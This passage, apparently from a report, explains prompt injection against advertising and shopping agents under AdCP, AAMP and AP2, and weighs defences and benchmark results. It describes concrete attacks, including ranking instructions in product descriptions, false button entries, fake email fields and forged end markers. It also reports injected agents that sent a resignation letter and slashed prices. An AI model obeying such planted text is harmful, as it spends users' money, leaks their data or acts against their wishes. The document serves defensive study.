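An advertiser always wants to influence the answer, so influence alone doesn't make an advertisement an injection. Affinity's sample advertiser is a golf resort with supervised activities for children. If an assistant repeats that claim and marks it as sponsored, the result is paid persuasion, which the operator agreed to and the user knows to treat with caution. If the claim is false, the advertiser has misled the user, but the model has still treated the text as information rather than as instructions.

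If the operator tells the model to favour the resort and avoid the word "sponsored", the answer has an undisclosed bias. The model is following an instruction from the party entitled to give it, so this isn't prompt injection either. The bias may harm users more than a clumsy injection would, and defences against injection won't prevent it. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) instead calls for governments to regulate commercial influence in AI systems and for companies to be transparent about their commercial incentives.

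An advertisement becomes an injection when the model obeys the advertiser's text as an instruction. For example, a resort's description in an ad might tell the model to leave out rival resorts or to ask for the user's phone number.

When an operator has told a model to include advertising in its answers, it is hard to tell whether the model has accepted an advertiser's claim or followed a request in the ad. If a resort's ad calls it the first choice for families and the model lists it first, either could be the reason. The operator can still compare the answer with its own instructions. If it asked for one sponsored mention among several independent suggestions and those suggestions are missing, the advertiser's text is a likely cause. This comparison is much less useful if the operator told the model to include offers whether or not they are relevant.

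## What can a seller inject when an agent does the buying?

A buying agent can't compare products without reading the sellers' own descriptions of them. A web agent may come across an injected advertisement by chance, but a buying agent requests the seller's text and then decides how to spend money. Companies are building such agents to buy advertising space and ordinary goods.

### Following one purchase of advertising space

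The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is a set of message formats that lets one company's AI agent buy advertising from another's. More than 20 companies, including Yahoo, PubMatic and Magnite, supported its launch on 15 October 2025 (Ostwal, 2025, *Yahoo, PubMatic, and Others Launch New Standard for Agentic Advertising*). The messages travel over MCP, the tool standard described earlier, or over A2A, a standard for how agents communicate with each other.

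OpenRTB handles the sale of a single ad view in a fraction of a second. AdCP covers the earlier work of finding suitable space, agreeing on a price and setting up a campaign. Magnite (2026), which sells advertising space for publishers, describes a language model on each side. The buyer's model turns a campaign brief or the advertiser's website into a structured request, and the seller's model matches the request with audiences and space. Each model therefore reads text that another company wrote.

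Suppose the shoe company from the earlier example has its agent buy video advertising for a new trail shoe. Following AdCP's instruction file for buying agents, the agent first calls a function named `get_products` on a publisher's sales agent. The call includes a brief describing in ordinary language what the advertiser wants, and the company's web domain, where agents can find a file called brand.json with the company's name, colours and guidelines. PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) launches for advertising automation* reports that this step takes around 60 seconds because the seller's system runs a model and searches documents.

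The sales agent replies with a list of products, which are packages of advertising space. Each has an identifier, a name, a description and pricing options. The buyer's agent compares the products and can ask the seller to refine the list.

The agent then calls `list_creative_formats` to find out which sizes, lengths and file types the publisher accepts. A format can include the address of another company's agent that defines it, so the buyer's agent may fetch text from a company outside the deal. The reply states whether the list came from the publisher, a community copy or the sales agent's own products. This basic provenance record covers only the origin of the list.

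Finally, the agent calls `create_media_buy` to place the order. This message mostly contains identifiers, dates and amounts of money. Someone at the publisher may have to approve the order, which can take days.

| Text | Who writes it | Who reads it | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Advertiser or its agent | Seller's agent | Free text in `get_products` |
| Brand file | Advertiser | Agents that look up the brand | Fetched from the advertiser's domain |
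| Product name and description | Seller | Buyer's agent | Free text in the seller's reply |
| Creative specification | Publisher, seller or a company that defines formats | Buyer's agent | In a reply, or fetched from another address |
| Order | Buyer's agent | Seller's system | Identifiers, dates and amounts in `create_media_buy` |

AdCP's software checks every message against a schema, a formal description of the fields it may contain. The schema can require a budget to be a number and a description to be text. If a seller writes a description instructing buying agents to spend the whole budget on its package, the description still passes the check because it is text. The order itself has little room for an injection, but the model reads the description before choosing the product and the amount, so a manipulated order can look completely normal.

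Advertisers can attack sellers in the same way. A brief could include an instruction for the sales agent to offer its best ad space at the lowest price, though this would work only if the publisher lets the model set prices.

The brand file is another possible route for injection. According to a copy of AdCP's *Release notes* for version 3.1, agents trust a brand's logo, tone and tagline if the file comes over a secure connection from the brand's own domain, but a claim that one company owns another needs confirmation from both. A file sent over a secure connection could still contain an injected instruction, as any web page could.

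Snyk's *adcp-media-buy* (2026), a security audit of the instruction file, lists the brand file and the format addresses as possible routes for indirect injection. It rates the instruction file medium risk, partly because an agent that fetches this outside content can also place orders and change budgets. Snyk assessed the design and doesn't report an attack.

### IAB Tech Lab's approach

IAB Tech Lab, the standards body behind OpenRTB, has a competing set of standards called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). Rijo (2026), in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*, reports a comparison by Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of Adform, which sells software to both buyers and sellers of advertising. AAMP extends OpenRTB and OpenDirect, a standard for direct purchases, and adds a layer for finding packages, negotiating and setting up campaigns. Developers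 who use AAMP can keep their existing tools, such as those that limit how often a person sees an advertisement, but must know OpenRTB's conventions. AdCP is more abstract and describes what the system that runs a campaign must do.

Schlosser found that AAMP and AdCP do largely the same job. IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer, Shailley Singh, counted 13 overlapping functions, as Rijo reports in *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions* (2026). Both standards let agents from different companies find packages and negotiate over them, so a buyer's model is likely to read sellers' descriptions under either one.

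AAMP has an optional way to limit which sellers' text reaches the model. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* describes a feature that connects the buyer's agent to a platform where companies vet their suppliers. The feature removes unapproved sellers before the agent processes them, and checks again just before the purchase. This would stop an unvetted seller from sending an injected description to the model. However, an approved seller can still write whatever it likes, and the feature is off by default.

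### What an access token proves

The Prebid community, a group of ad tech developers, maintains the reference version of AdCP's seller software, which publishers can use or adapt. A preview version of its documentation describes ordinary security measures for buying agents. Prebid gives each agent an access token, a secret string sent with every request. The software stores only a hash of the token, a scrambled form that doesn't reveal the original, so someone who stole the database couldn't use the tokens. A publisher can revoke a token or set an expiry date.

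In Prebid's example for buyers, the token is in the request's header and the brief is in its body. The brief is for display advertisements aimed at technology professionals in the United States. If an advertiser with a valid token put an instruction for the sales agent in the brief, the software would correctly confirm the advertiser's identity and accept the request. Prebid's security model covers identity, encryption and access to data, but doesn't mention prompt injection or any check on the brief's wording.

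AdCP's signatures have the same limitation. Companies can sign their requests, and recipients can check the signatures against published keys. A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but a dishonest seller can still sign a description that contains an injection.

Identity checks can still limit the damage. Several publishers may share one installation of Prebid's software. It identifies the publisher from the web address used for each request, then restricts every database query to that publisher's records. Ordinary code applies this restriction, so instructions that a brief injects into a model can't remove it. The software also logs every operation with the buyer's identity and network address, which would help a publisher trace a suspicious order.

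### Checks on the order, and how much money is at stake

AdCP also lets a buyer or seller check the order itself. Its developer reference (AdCP, 2026) includes a function, `check_governance`, that compares an action with the advertiser's campaign plan. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)*, the check covers budget limits, brand safety and compliance, and refers an order to a person if the order exceeds the agent's authority. The approval is signed so that another agent can't forge it.

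This check can stop a $60,000 order when the plan's budget is $50,000, however persuasive the seller's description was. But the plan's identifier is an optional field in `create_media_buy`, so the message format alone doesn't require the check. An order for a poor package can also pass if it fits the budget and meets the other rules.

AdCP also requires each order to have an "idempotency key", a code that prevents the seller from processing the same order twice if the buyer's software resends it after a network failure. If the model revises its plan and produces a different order, under AdCP's instructions, developers should use a new key because the agent now intends something new. If an injection led the agent to place a second, slightly different order, that order would also get a new key, so this safeguard would not block it.

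ClawHub's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) Advertising* (2026), an automated audit of another instruction file for AdCP, recommends firm budget limits and human approval before an agent launches or changes a campaign. The audit found no obvious sign of malice, but labelled the file "suspicious" because an agent following it could spend real money without clearly documented approval limits.

So far, little money is at risk. Magnite ran its first AdCP test in December 2025, and companies such as Dappier have launched their own sales agents. In July 2026, MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) found some adoption, slowed by the debate over standards. Schlosser said in September that very little money passed through either AdCP or AAMP. He has a commercial interest, since Adform would pay engineers to support both, but he also sees customer demand directly. He thinks buyers want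 agents to assist them more than to act alone, which suggests that people will keep reviewing many orders.

Neither Snyk nor ClawHub reports an injection in a live ad purchase, and no confirmed case is widely known. This is weak evidence of safety because there have been few purchases to attack. A successful injection might also look like an ordinary campaign that performed poorly, especially if the seller delivered every view it promised.

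### What StakeBench found in an online shop

Researchers have tested injections on shopping agents much more thoroughly. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, the test of shopping agents mentioned earlier. It uses a working imitation of an online shop, where an agent can search, compare products, and place and manage orders. (This is a different group from the researchers behind AdInject and the Atlas leak tests, whose first authors are also named Wang.)

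For indirect injection, the attacker could change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product information. The researchers wrote 13 types of indirect attack and, for comparison, nine types of direct attack, in which the attacker alters the user's request. They adapted each type to 12 product categories and ran the resulting 264 cases three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 trials, of which 1,872 were indirect. The agents paired each of two browser programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with each of two models.

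| Agent and model | Indirect attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and its decisions on attack success matched those of human reviewers in 90.66% of the runs they checked. Direct attacks succeeded in 77% to 92% of trials, depending on the agent.

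Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. A company that tests only a model therefore can't predict how its finished agent will behave.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the attacks by victim. Attacks on other sellers, such as distorted reviews or malicious cancellations, succeeded in 57 to 60% of trials. Attacks on the user, such as an unwanted purchase or a leak of personal data, succeeded in about half of trials but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one in five, so a user who only checked whether the agent had finished its task would miss many of them.

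The most effective instructions resembled the user's own request. In one test, the attacker tried to make the agent buy a particular product. The attack succeeded in 71% of trials with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser when the product was in the category the user wanted, but in only 31% and 28% when it was from another category. A direct competitor is therefore better placed to attack than a seller of unrelated products, and has more to gain from the sale.

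Better navigation could make an agent easier to attack. BrowserUse made the attacker's purchase in 70.8% of trials when it started from the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it started at the injected instruction. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents failing before they reached the attacker's text. A more capable agent would reach that text more often, though it might also be better at rejecting it. The newest models in the ANGLER experiment rarely completed an attack that arrived through a web page, and StakeBench used older models.

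In another test, the researchers put an injection in a negative review and gave the review a contradictory rating. The injection's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 55.56% to 19.44%, apparently because the model treated the rating as a warning sign. Gemini followed the injection in 86.11% of trials with or without the contradiction. Such contradictions offer little protection in practice because an attacker who writes a review also chooses its rating.

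### The altered product image

StakeBench's image test shows how a seller can influence an agent by changing only a product's picture. The agent had to choose between packs of 8, 12 and 15 cans of Diet Pepsi, and it originally chose the 12-pack 70% of the time. When the researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of the 15-pack, that pack's share rose from 10% to 76.67%, while the 12-pack's fell to 20%.

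When the page also showed ratings, including a low one for the 15-pack, the agent chose that pack 23.33% of the time. That is still above the original 10%, but the published results don't include a run with ratings and the unaltered picture, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference came from the image. The researchers call the study small, and the percentages are consistent with about 30 choices in each condition.

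The image made false claims rather than giving the agent an order, so a shop would have to check whether the claims in product pictures are true.

### A payment system that expects manipulated agents

When an agent can make payments, a poor choice can lose the buyer money. In Zscaler's sandbox, four models paid for a fake software licence. The *Security and Privacy Considerations* for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" at present. It requires developers to treat every model and agent as a potential attacker.

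AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what someone has authorised. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the document. When a user lets an agent shop alone, a purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The user signs an "open" mandate with limits, such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted sellers. It names the agent's key, so no other agent can use it.
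2. The agent looks for a product, and the merchant signs its offer.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for this one purchase. Codes calculated from the open mandate and the offer tie all three together.
4. The merchant checks that the mandate matches the current offer. The merchant's payment processor and the company that holds the user's payment details check the signatures and limits, and only then does the merchant receive a payment token.

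A manipulated agent can't raise the price after the user has approved it, pay a seller outside the permitted list or reuse an old approval for a different order. These protections hold even if the model doesn't recognise an injection. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* also advises developers to give mandates an expiry time, so an agent can't use an approval indefinitely.

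AP2 treats poor product choices as a separate threat. According to AP2, the limits still restrict the worst possible loss, even if an injection steers the agent to a bad product. The merchant's signature shows that nobody altered the offer after it was signed, but the offer may already have contained the injection.

The signed record also matters in a dispute. AP2 raises the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network should be responsible for a wrong purchase. If an injection led to an order within the user's limits, the mandate could count against the user, because it would show a valid authorisation.

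### Merchant text in an AP2 shopping agent

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested what a merchant could do before anyone signs the final order. They built a four-agent shopping system on the version of AP2 in which the user is present and approves the purchase. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the paper, an Intent Mandate records what the user wants, a Cart Mandate sets out the order and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. These names differ from those in AP2's current security guidance.

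A user asked for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. The researchers then added an instruction to one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, and the agent did so in all ten trials. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes, for example about the brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the effect of the injection was less certain.

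The attacker succeeded in getting a product to the top of the list, but the user still had to approve the order. At that point the user could catch the wrong brand or an unexpected price. They are less likely to catch a product that looks reasonable, because the cart shows the agent's choice and not the better products it ranked lower. The study used only one model and one shopping request, so the ten successes don't establish a general rate.

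Debi and colleagues also tested a direct attack, in which a dishonest user asked for other customers' payment details. The system exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials. In one of these, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking again. The researchers built the shopping system themselves, so the leak may reflect their implementation more than AP2's design. The same attack would be harder to carry out against Prebid's software, which takes a buyer's identity from the access token, not from the conversation.

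None of the attacks broke a signature. The ranking result confirms the weakness described in AP2's own guidance, that a mandate can protect an order from changes but can't show that the agent chose well.

### A campaign budget and a cap on each order

The shoe company can use spending limits in the same way. Suppose it gives its buying agent a $50,000 campaign budget and a cap of $10,000 per order. One honest publisher charges $20 per thousand views. A second seller charges $35 for similar views, and its product description contains an instruction for buying agents to choose this package and order the maximum.

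If the agent obeys, it places a $10,000 order and gets about 286,000 views. The honest publisher would have supplied 500,000 for the same money, so the company loses about 214,000 views, worth nearly $4,300 at the honest publisher's price. If the second seller's views came from bots and were worthless, the company would lose the full $10,000. A check on the amount would approve the order in either case because it is within the cap.

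The agent could also place more orders. The maximum loss then depends on which limits the company's software enforces:

| Limits enforced | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| None | Whatever the company's account allows |
| $10,000 per order | No fixed maximum; 12 orders would cost $120,000 |
| $50,000 for the campaign | $50,000, possibly in a single order |
| Both | $50,000, in at least five orders |

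The agent can still spend $50,000 under the cap, but it has to split the money among several orders, which gives someone at the company a chance to read the first delivery report and stop the campaign. The agent could place all five orders within a minute, before anyone can step in, so the company might also require a delay or a person's approval between orders.

The software that counts the orders must be separate from the model, or an attacker could use an injection to tell the model that an earlier order had failed. AP2 describes a similar attack, in which a manipulated agent uses one open mandate for several purchases. Its guidance forbids the agent from signing an overlapping purchase until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one was rejected, and requires developers to protect these receipts from the model. Oddly, the rule about signing is addressed to the agent's "non-deterministic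 portion", which would normally be the model. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

More specific limits can prevent some poor choices. If the shoe company also set a maximum price of $25 per thousand views, its software would reject the $35 package. But the second seller could then lower its price to $25 and still use the injection to win an order that should have gone to the $20 publisher.

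## Can a model or a filter learn to ignore instructions in outside content?

Spending limits reduce the damage a manipulated agent can do but don't prevent the manipulation. Developers try to prevent it by training models to prioritise some sources of instructions over others, marking outside text as data, scanning content with separate classifiers, and training models against automated attackers. Simple injected commands now rarely work on the best models. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often, and some attacks contain no command that a model or filter could learn to ignore.

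### Ranking and marking text

Researchers at OpenAI introduced training for the instruction hierarchy in 2024. In one type of training example, a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and the model learns to answer as if that instruction weren't there. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a shoe review, and the review contains a sentence instructing the model to recommend a particular brand. The model should write the same summary it would have written without that sentence.

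This kind of training works well against familiar attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 injected instructions on an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no defence except the model's own training. Only 0.2% succeeded. The instructions came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, so OpenAI may have trained the model on similar ones.

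However, the training only makes the model more likely to ignore instructions in outside content; it doesn't guarantee that it will. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence the model more than its role label does. A wrong label can even make the training work against the user, as when an operator pastes an advertiser's offer into the system prompt.

Microsoft's method, spotlighting, makes outside text, such as a web page, look different from the instructions before the model reads it. The operator's software can put markers around the text, insert an unusual character between all the words, or encode the text in a form the model can read. The operator then states in the prompt that anything in this form is only information. David C mentions that even simple tags around outside content can help.

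An operator can use spotlighting without retraining the model, which suits a small company that rents one from a large developer. It also helps the model more than a general warning like those in the AdInject experiment, because the model doesn't have to work out which passages the warning covers. But the model still has to understand the marked text to use it, so it can still follow an instruction there. An attacker who learns what the markers look like can write a false end marker and put instructions after it, unless the software chooses new markers for each request. An agent that works from screenshots receives pixels, which the software can't mark word by word.

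### Filters before and after the model

A classifier is a model trained to sort its input into categories, such as "injection" and "harmless". Operators can place one before the main model to scan web pages and tool results, or after it to check each action the agent proposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes both arrangements in the company's coding agent. "Probes" inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and a second classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

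In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for web agents on about 177,000 examples. It examines the page's code and appearance while the agent works, so it adds no delay. They also trained it on injections aimed at the classifier itself, the kind of attack the "military glasses" scammer tried on an ad reviewer. They report that it found nearly all attacks in unfamiliar test sets and raised few false alarms.

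False alarms matter because injections are rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed them on about one page in 124,000. A filter that caught every injection but wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000 would raise about 124 false alarms for each real attack. The agent would lose many useful pages if the operator blocked every flagged page, and a person reviewing them instead would soon get used to dismissing alarms.

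Some filters also miss most attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available input filter, detected 326 (34.9%) of the 935 AgentDojo instructions that Choi and colleagues ran through it. David C advises against using a list of known phrases to block attacks, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Training against an automated attacker

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI described a way to find new wordings before criminals do.

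 In December 2025, OpenAI explained that it had trained a language model to attack Atlas's browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success and gradually adopts whatever earns the reward. Each attack develops in a loop:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection, for example in an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
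3. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, so that it learns to ignore them and continue the user's task.

The attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to them. One of its successful attacks was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and gave the updated model to all Atlas users.

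OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger version that trains the attacker and several defending models at the same time. The defenders earn a reward only if they resist the attack and also finish their original task, so they can't succeed by refusing everything. As they improve, the attacker has to find new methods. In some scenarios the attacker controls a banner on a web page, which is close to an advertiser's position.

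GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public test, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel a customer's order.

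OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had found attacks that used imitation reasoning, similar to those in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI already knew about this type of attack and had trained against it.

The variety of attacks in training seems to matter more than their number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated. A collection drawn from live web pages could easily have this problem, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected there.

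### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on attacks that other people wrote before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence first, so adaptive testing uses an attacker who knows how the defence works and revises the attack until it gets through. Against a filter, for instance, the attacker can try many wordings, keep those the filter rates least suspicious, and revise them further.

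In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks this way, and their stronger attacks bypassed defences that had seemed effective. A defence that fails such a test may still stop careless attackers, but its original success rate doesn't apply to anyone who tries to get round it. Cao and colleagues say that their defence, WARD, withstands adaptive attacks, but they ran those tests themselves, so an independent attacker might do better.

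Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes both kinds of test. The fixed attacks come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

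The adaptive test used Shade, an automated attacker also made by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. The results below are for models that reason before they answer.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
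| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted the fixed attacks better than Opus 5 but did much worse against the trained attacker. In the fixed benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers succeeded against it only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The two tests use different scenarios, but a buyer who saw only the first result would think the model was much safer. The probes helped every model in the table, but even with them, an attacker with 200 attempts could succeed against Fable 5.1 in almost half of the scenarios.

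Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. A real attacker seldom knows the exact task in advance, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Shade didn't train against the newest models, so an attacker who could practise on them might do better.

### Comparing the developers' figures

Changes to a benchmark can make a model seem to get worse. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Opus 5 on an earlier edition of the Gray Swan benchmark. The September card gives 4.8%, but Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 became weaker.

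The earlier edition put the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports that the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks. These figures can both be correct, because OpenAI's covers single attempts at direct injection by an attacker whose methods the model was exposed to in training. It therefore provides little evidence about how the model handles text on a web page. For indirect injection, OpenAI reports over 97% accuracy on several of its own benchmarks, so the failure rate on those could still be close to 3%.

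Browsing has produced some of the best results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. But if attackers could break 2% of all such scenarios, a sample of 129 would contain no failures about 7% of the time. How the attacks are produced also matters. In the September card's browser test, Anthropic generated the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer models, where they still worked when the additional safeguards were off.

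Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Gemini. An operator's choice of model can therefore greatly affect how often attacks succeed, which matters particularly for companies that use open models to save money.

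Success rates also depend on how much of the attack an agent has to carry out for it to count as a success. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites rates between 16% and 86% from WASP, Meta's benchmark for web agents. The 86% refers to partial success, in which the agent starts to follow the injected instruction. Complete success, in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, is much less common.

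Complete success is the better measure of immediate harm, while partial success shows whether the attacker diverted the agent at all. If an agent opens the attacker's page but can't find the right button, the user avoids harm only because the agent lacks skill. A more capable agent might find the button, so a low rate of complete success may not last if the model still follows the attacker's instructions as far as it can.

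### A 1% risk, repeated

Even if only about 1% of attacks succeed, an agent may encounter enough of them for one to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate for one of Anthropic's browser agents as a meaningful risk. If 100 independent attacks each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At a 0.1% success rate, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts to have the same chance.

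This calculation assumes that the results are independent, like coin tosses. Real attempts often share the same model, task or wording, so an attack that fails once is likely to fail again. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 79% by the eighth attempt. In the test, it reached only 78.6% by the 200th.

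In the Shade results, too, the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios where the model was weak. If the 0.3% success rate were the same in every scenario, an attacker making 200 independent attempts at each would be expected to succeed at least once in about 18 of the 40. Against Sonnet 5, attackers succeeded in seven.

This concentration can help an advertiser. Suppose 100 copies of the same agent see one advertisement, and there is a 1% chance that its wording works on that agent every time and a 99% chance that it never works. The advertiser then has only a 1% chance of any success, but a success would affect all 100 users. The average number of victims is one, the same as if the wording had an independent 1% chance of working on each copy.

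Failed attempts can also affect whether later ones succeed. An attacker can learn from them and improve the next attempt, as Shade and GPT-Red do, or the operator can notice them and block the attacker before an attempt works.

### False data without a command

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described a different kind of attack, which they call agent data injection. The attacker gives the agent false information that appears to come from a trusted source, and the agent acts on it while carrying out the user's own request.

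For example, an email tool returns a list in which each message has a sender and a body, separated by punctuation. The email service fills in the sender, so an agent has good reason to trust it, but whoever writes the message can put anything in the body. If an attacker's message contains text laid out like a second email, the model may read it as a separate message from someone the user knows. Ordinary software would not make this mistake, because it follows exact rules about where a field ends. A model relies on how the text looks, and fake emails often fooled it even when their punctuation was wrong.

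Choi and colleagues use a formula to distinguish data injection from an injected command. The model receives instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*, and the attacker adds text *A* to *U*. If an injected command works, the model responds to (*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) almost as if it had received (*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*). If data injection works, it responds almost as if it had received (*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*), treating the attacker's text as trusted data rather than as an instruction. They still classify data injection as indirect prompt injection, although it doesn't fit the usual definition.

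Many web agents choose buttons by number, which makes them vulnerable. A reviewer can write text that looks like an entry for a harmless button but has a different button's number. When the agent chooses the harmless button, the browser clicks the other one. Researchers demonstrated this on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. In tests of six models from late 2025, the false button worked 33.3% to 100% of the time. False entries in other kinds of data, such as emails and calendars, worked 31.3% to 43.3% of the time.

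Of 108 data injections, 49.1% succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent that had obeyed 0.2% of injected commands. Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of them because it looks for text meant to command a model. A second filter, AlignmentCheck, examines whether the agent's actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals.

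The second filter fails because the agent's actions match the request. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice's latest invoice, and the agent pays a false one that appears to come from Alice, it has tried to do what the user wanted. Training the model to ignore commands in outside text doesn't help either, since the false invoice contains no command.

Data injection also differs from a seller's lie about a shoe because it misleads the agent about who made the claim. The agent may accept a seller's invented review as a customer's. With an ordinary lie, a careful agent can take into account that the claim comes from the seller.

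One partial defence is to add an unpredictable code to the names of genuine fields, so an attacker can't imitate them. This reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. Many of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list, such as an invented payment that the agent included in a total. Removing suspicious punctuation from outside text blocked most attacks in the tests of individual models, but accuracy on honest web tasks fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%, because web addresses and file names need punctuation. The only defence that stopped all 108 attacks on the agent was a redesign with strict rules on where untrusted data could go.

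### Whether a complete solution is possible

OpenAI said in a December 2025 post about Atlas that it doesn't expect a complete solution to prompt injection, which it compared to scams and social engineering. People still fall for scams after centuries of warnings because the scams change. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar conclusion from the way models work. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and he warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

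Neither statement is a proof. A future model design might separate instructions from data, and OpenAI's comparison is a forecast about attackers, though the company had a commercial reason to sound more optimistic about its own browser. Results since then support both statements. In September, Shade broke through Opus 5's defences in 27 of 40 coding scenarios without probes and in 11 with them, although a headline in The Decoder had suggested in July that the model might have solved injection in browsers.

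Reducing the success rate still helps, because it makes each successful attack more expensive. Suppose an attacker buys advertising at $20 per thousand views, and every view comes from an agent. At a success rate of 1%, each success costs $2. At 0.01%, each costs $200. If only one view in 100 comes from an agent, those costs rise to $200 and $20,000. An attacker who wants to sell a pair of shoes would give up long before the cost reached $20,000, but one who can empty a bank account might not.

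Posting a product review costs nothing, so the same calculation doesn't deter a dishonest reviewer. But a lower success rate means more failed attempts for every success. David C recommends that operators log what their agents do and investigate failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to perfect an attack and may reveal themselves before they succeed.

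## Can an agent be built so that outside content has little power over it?

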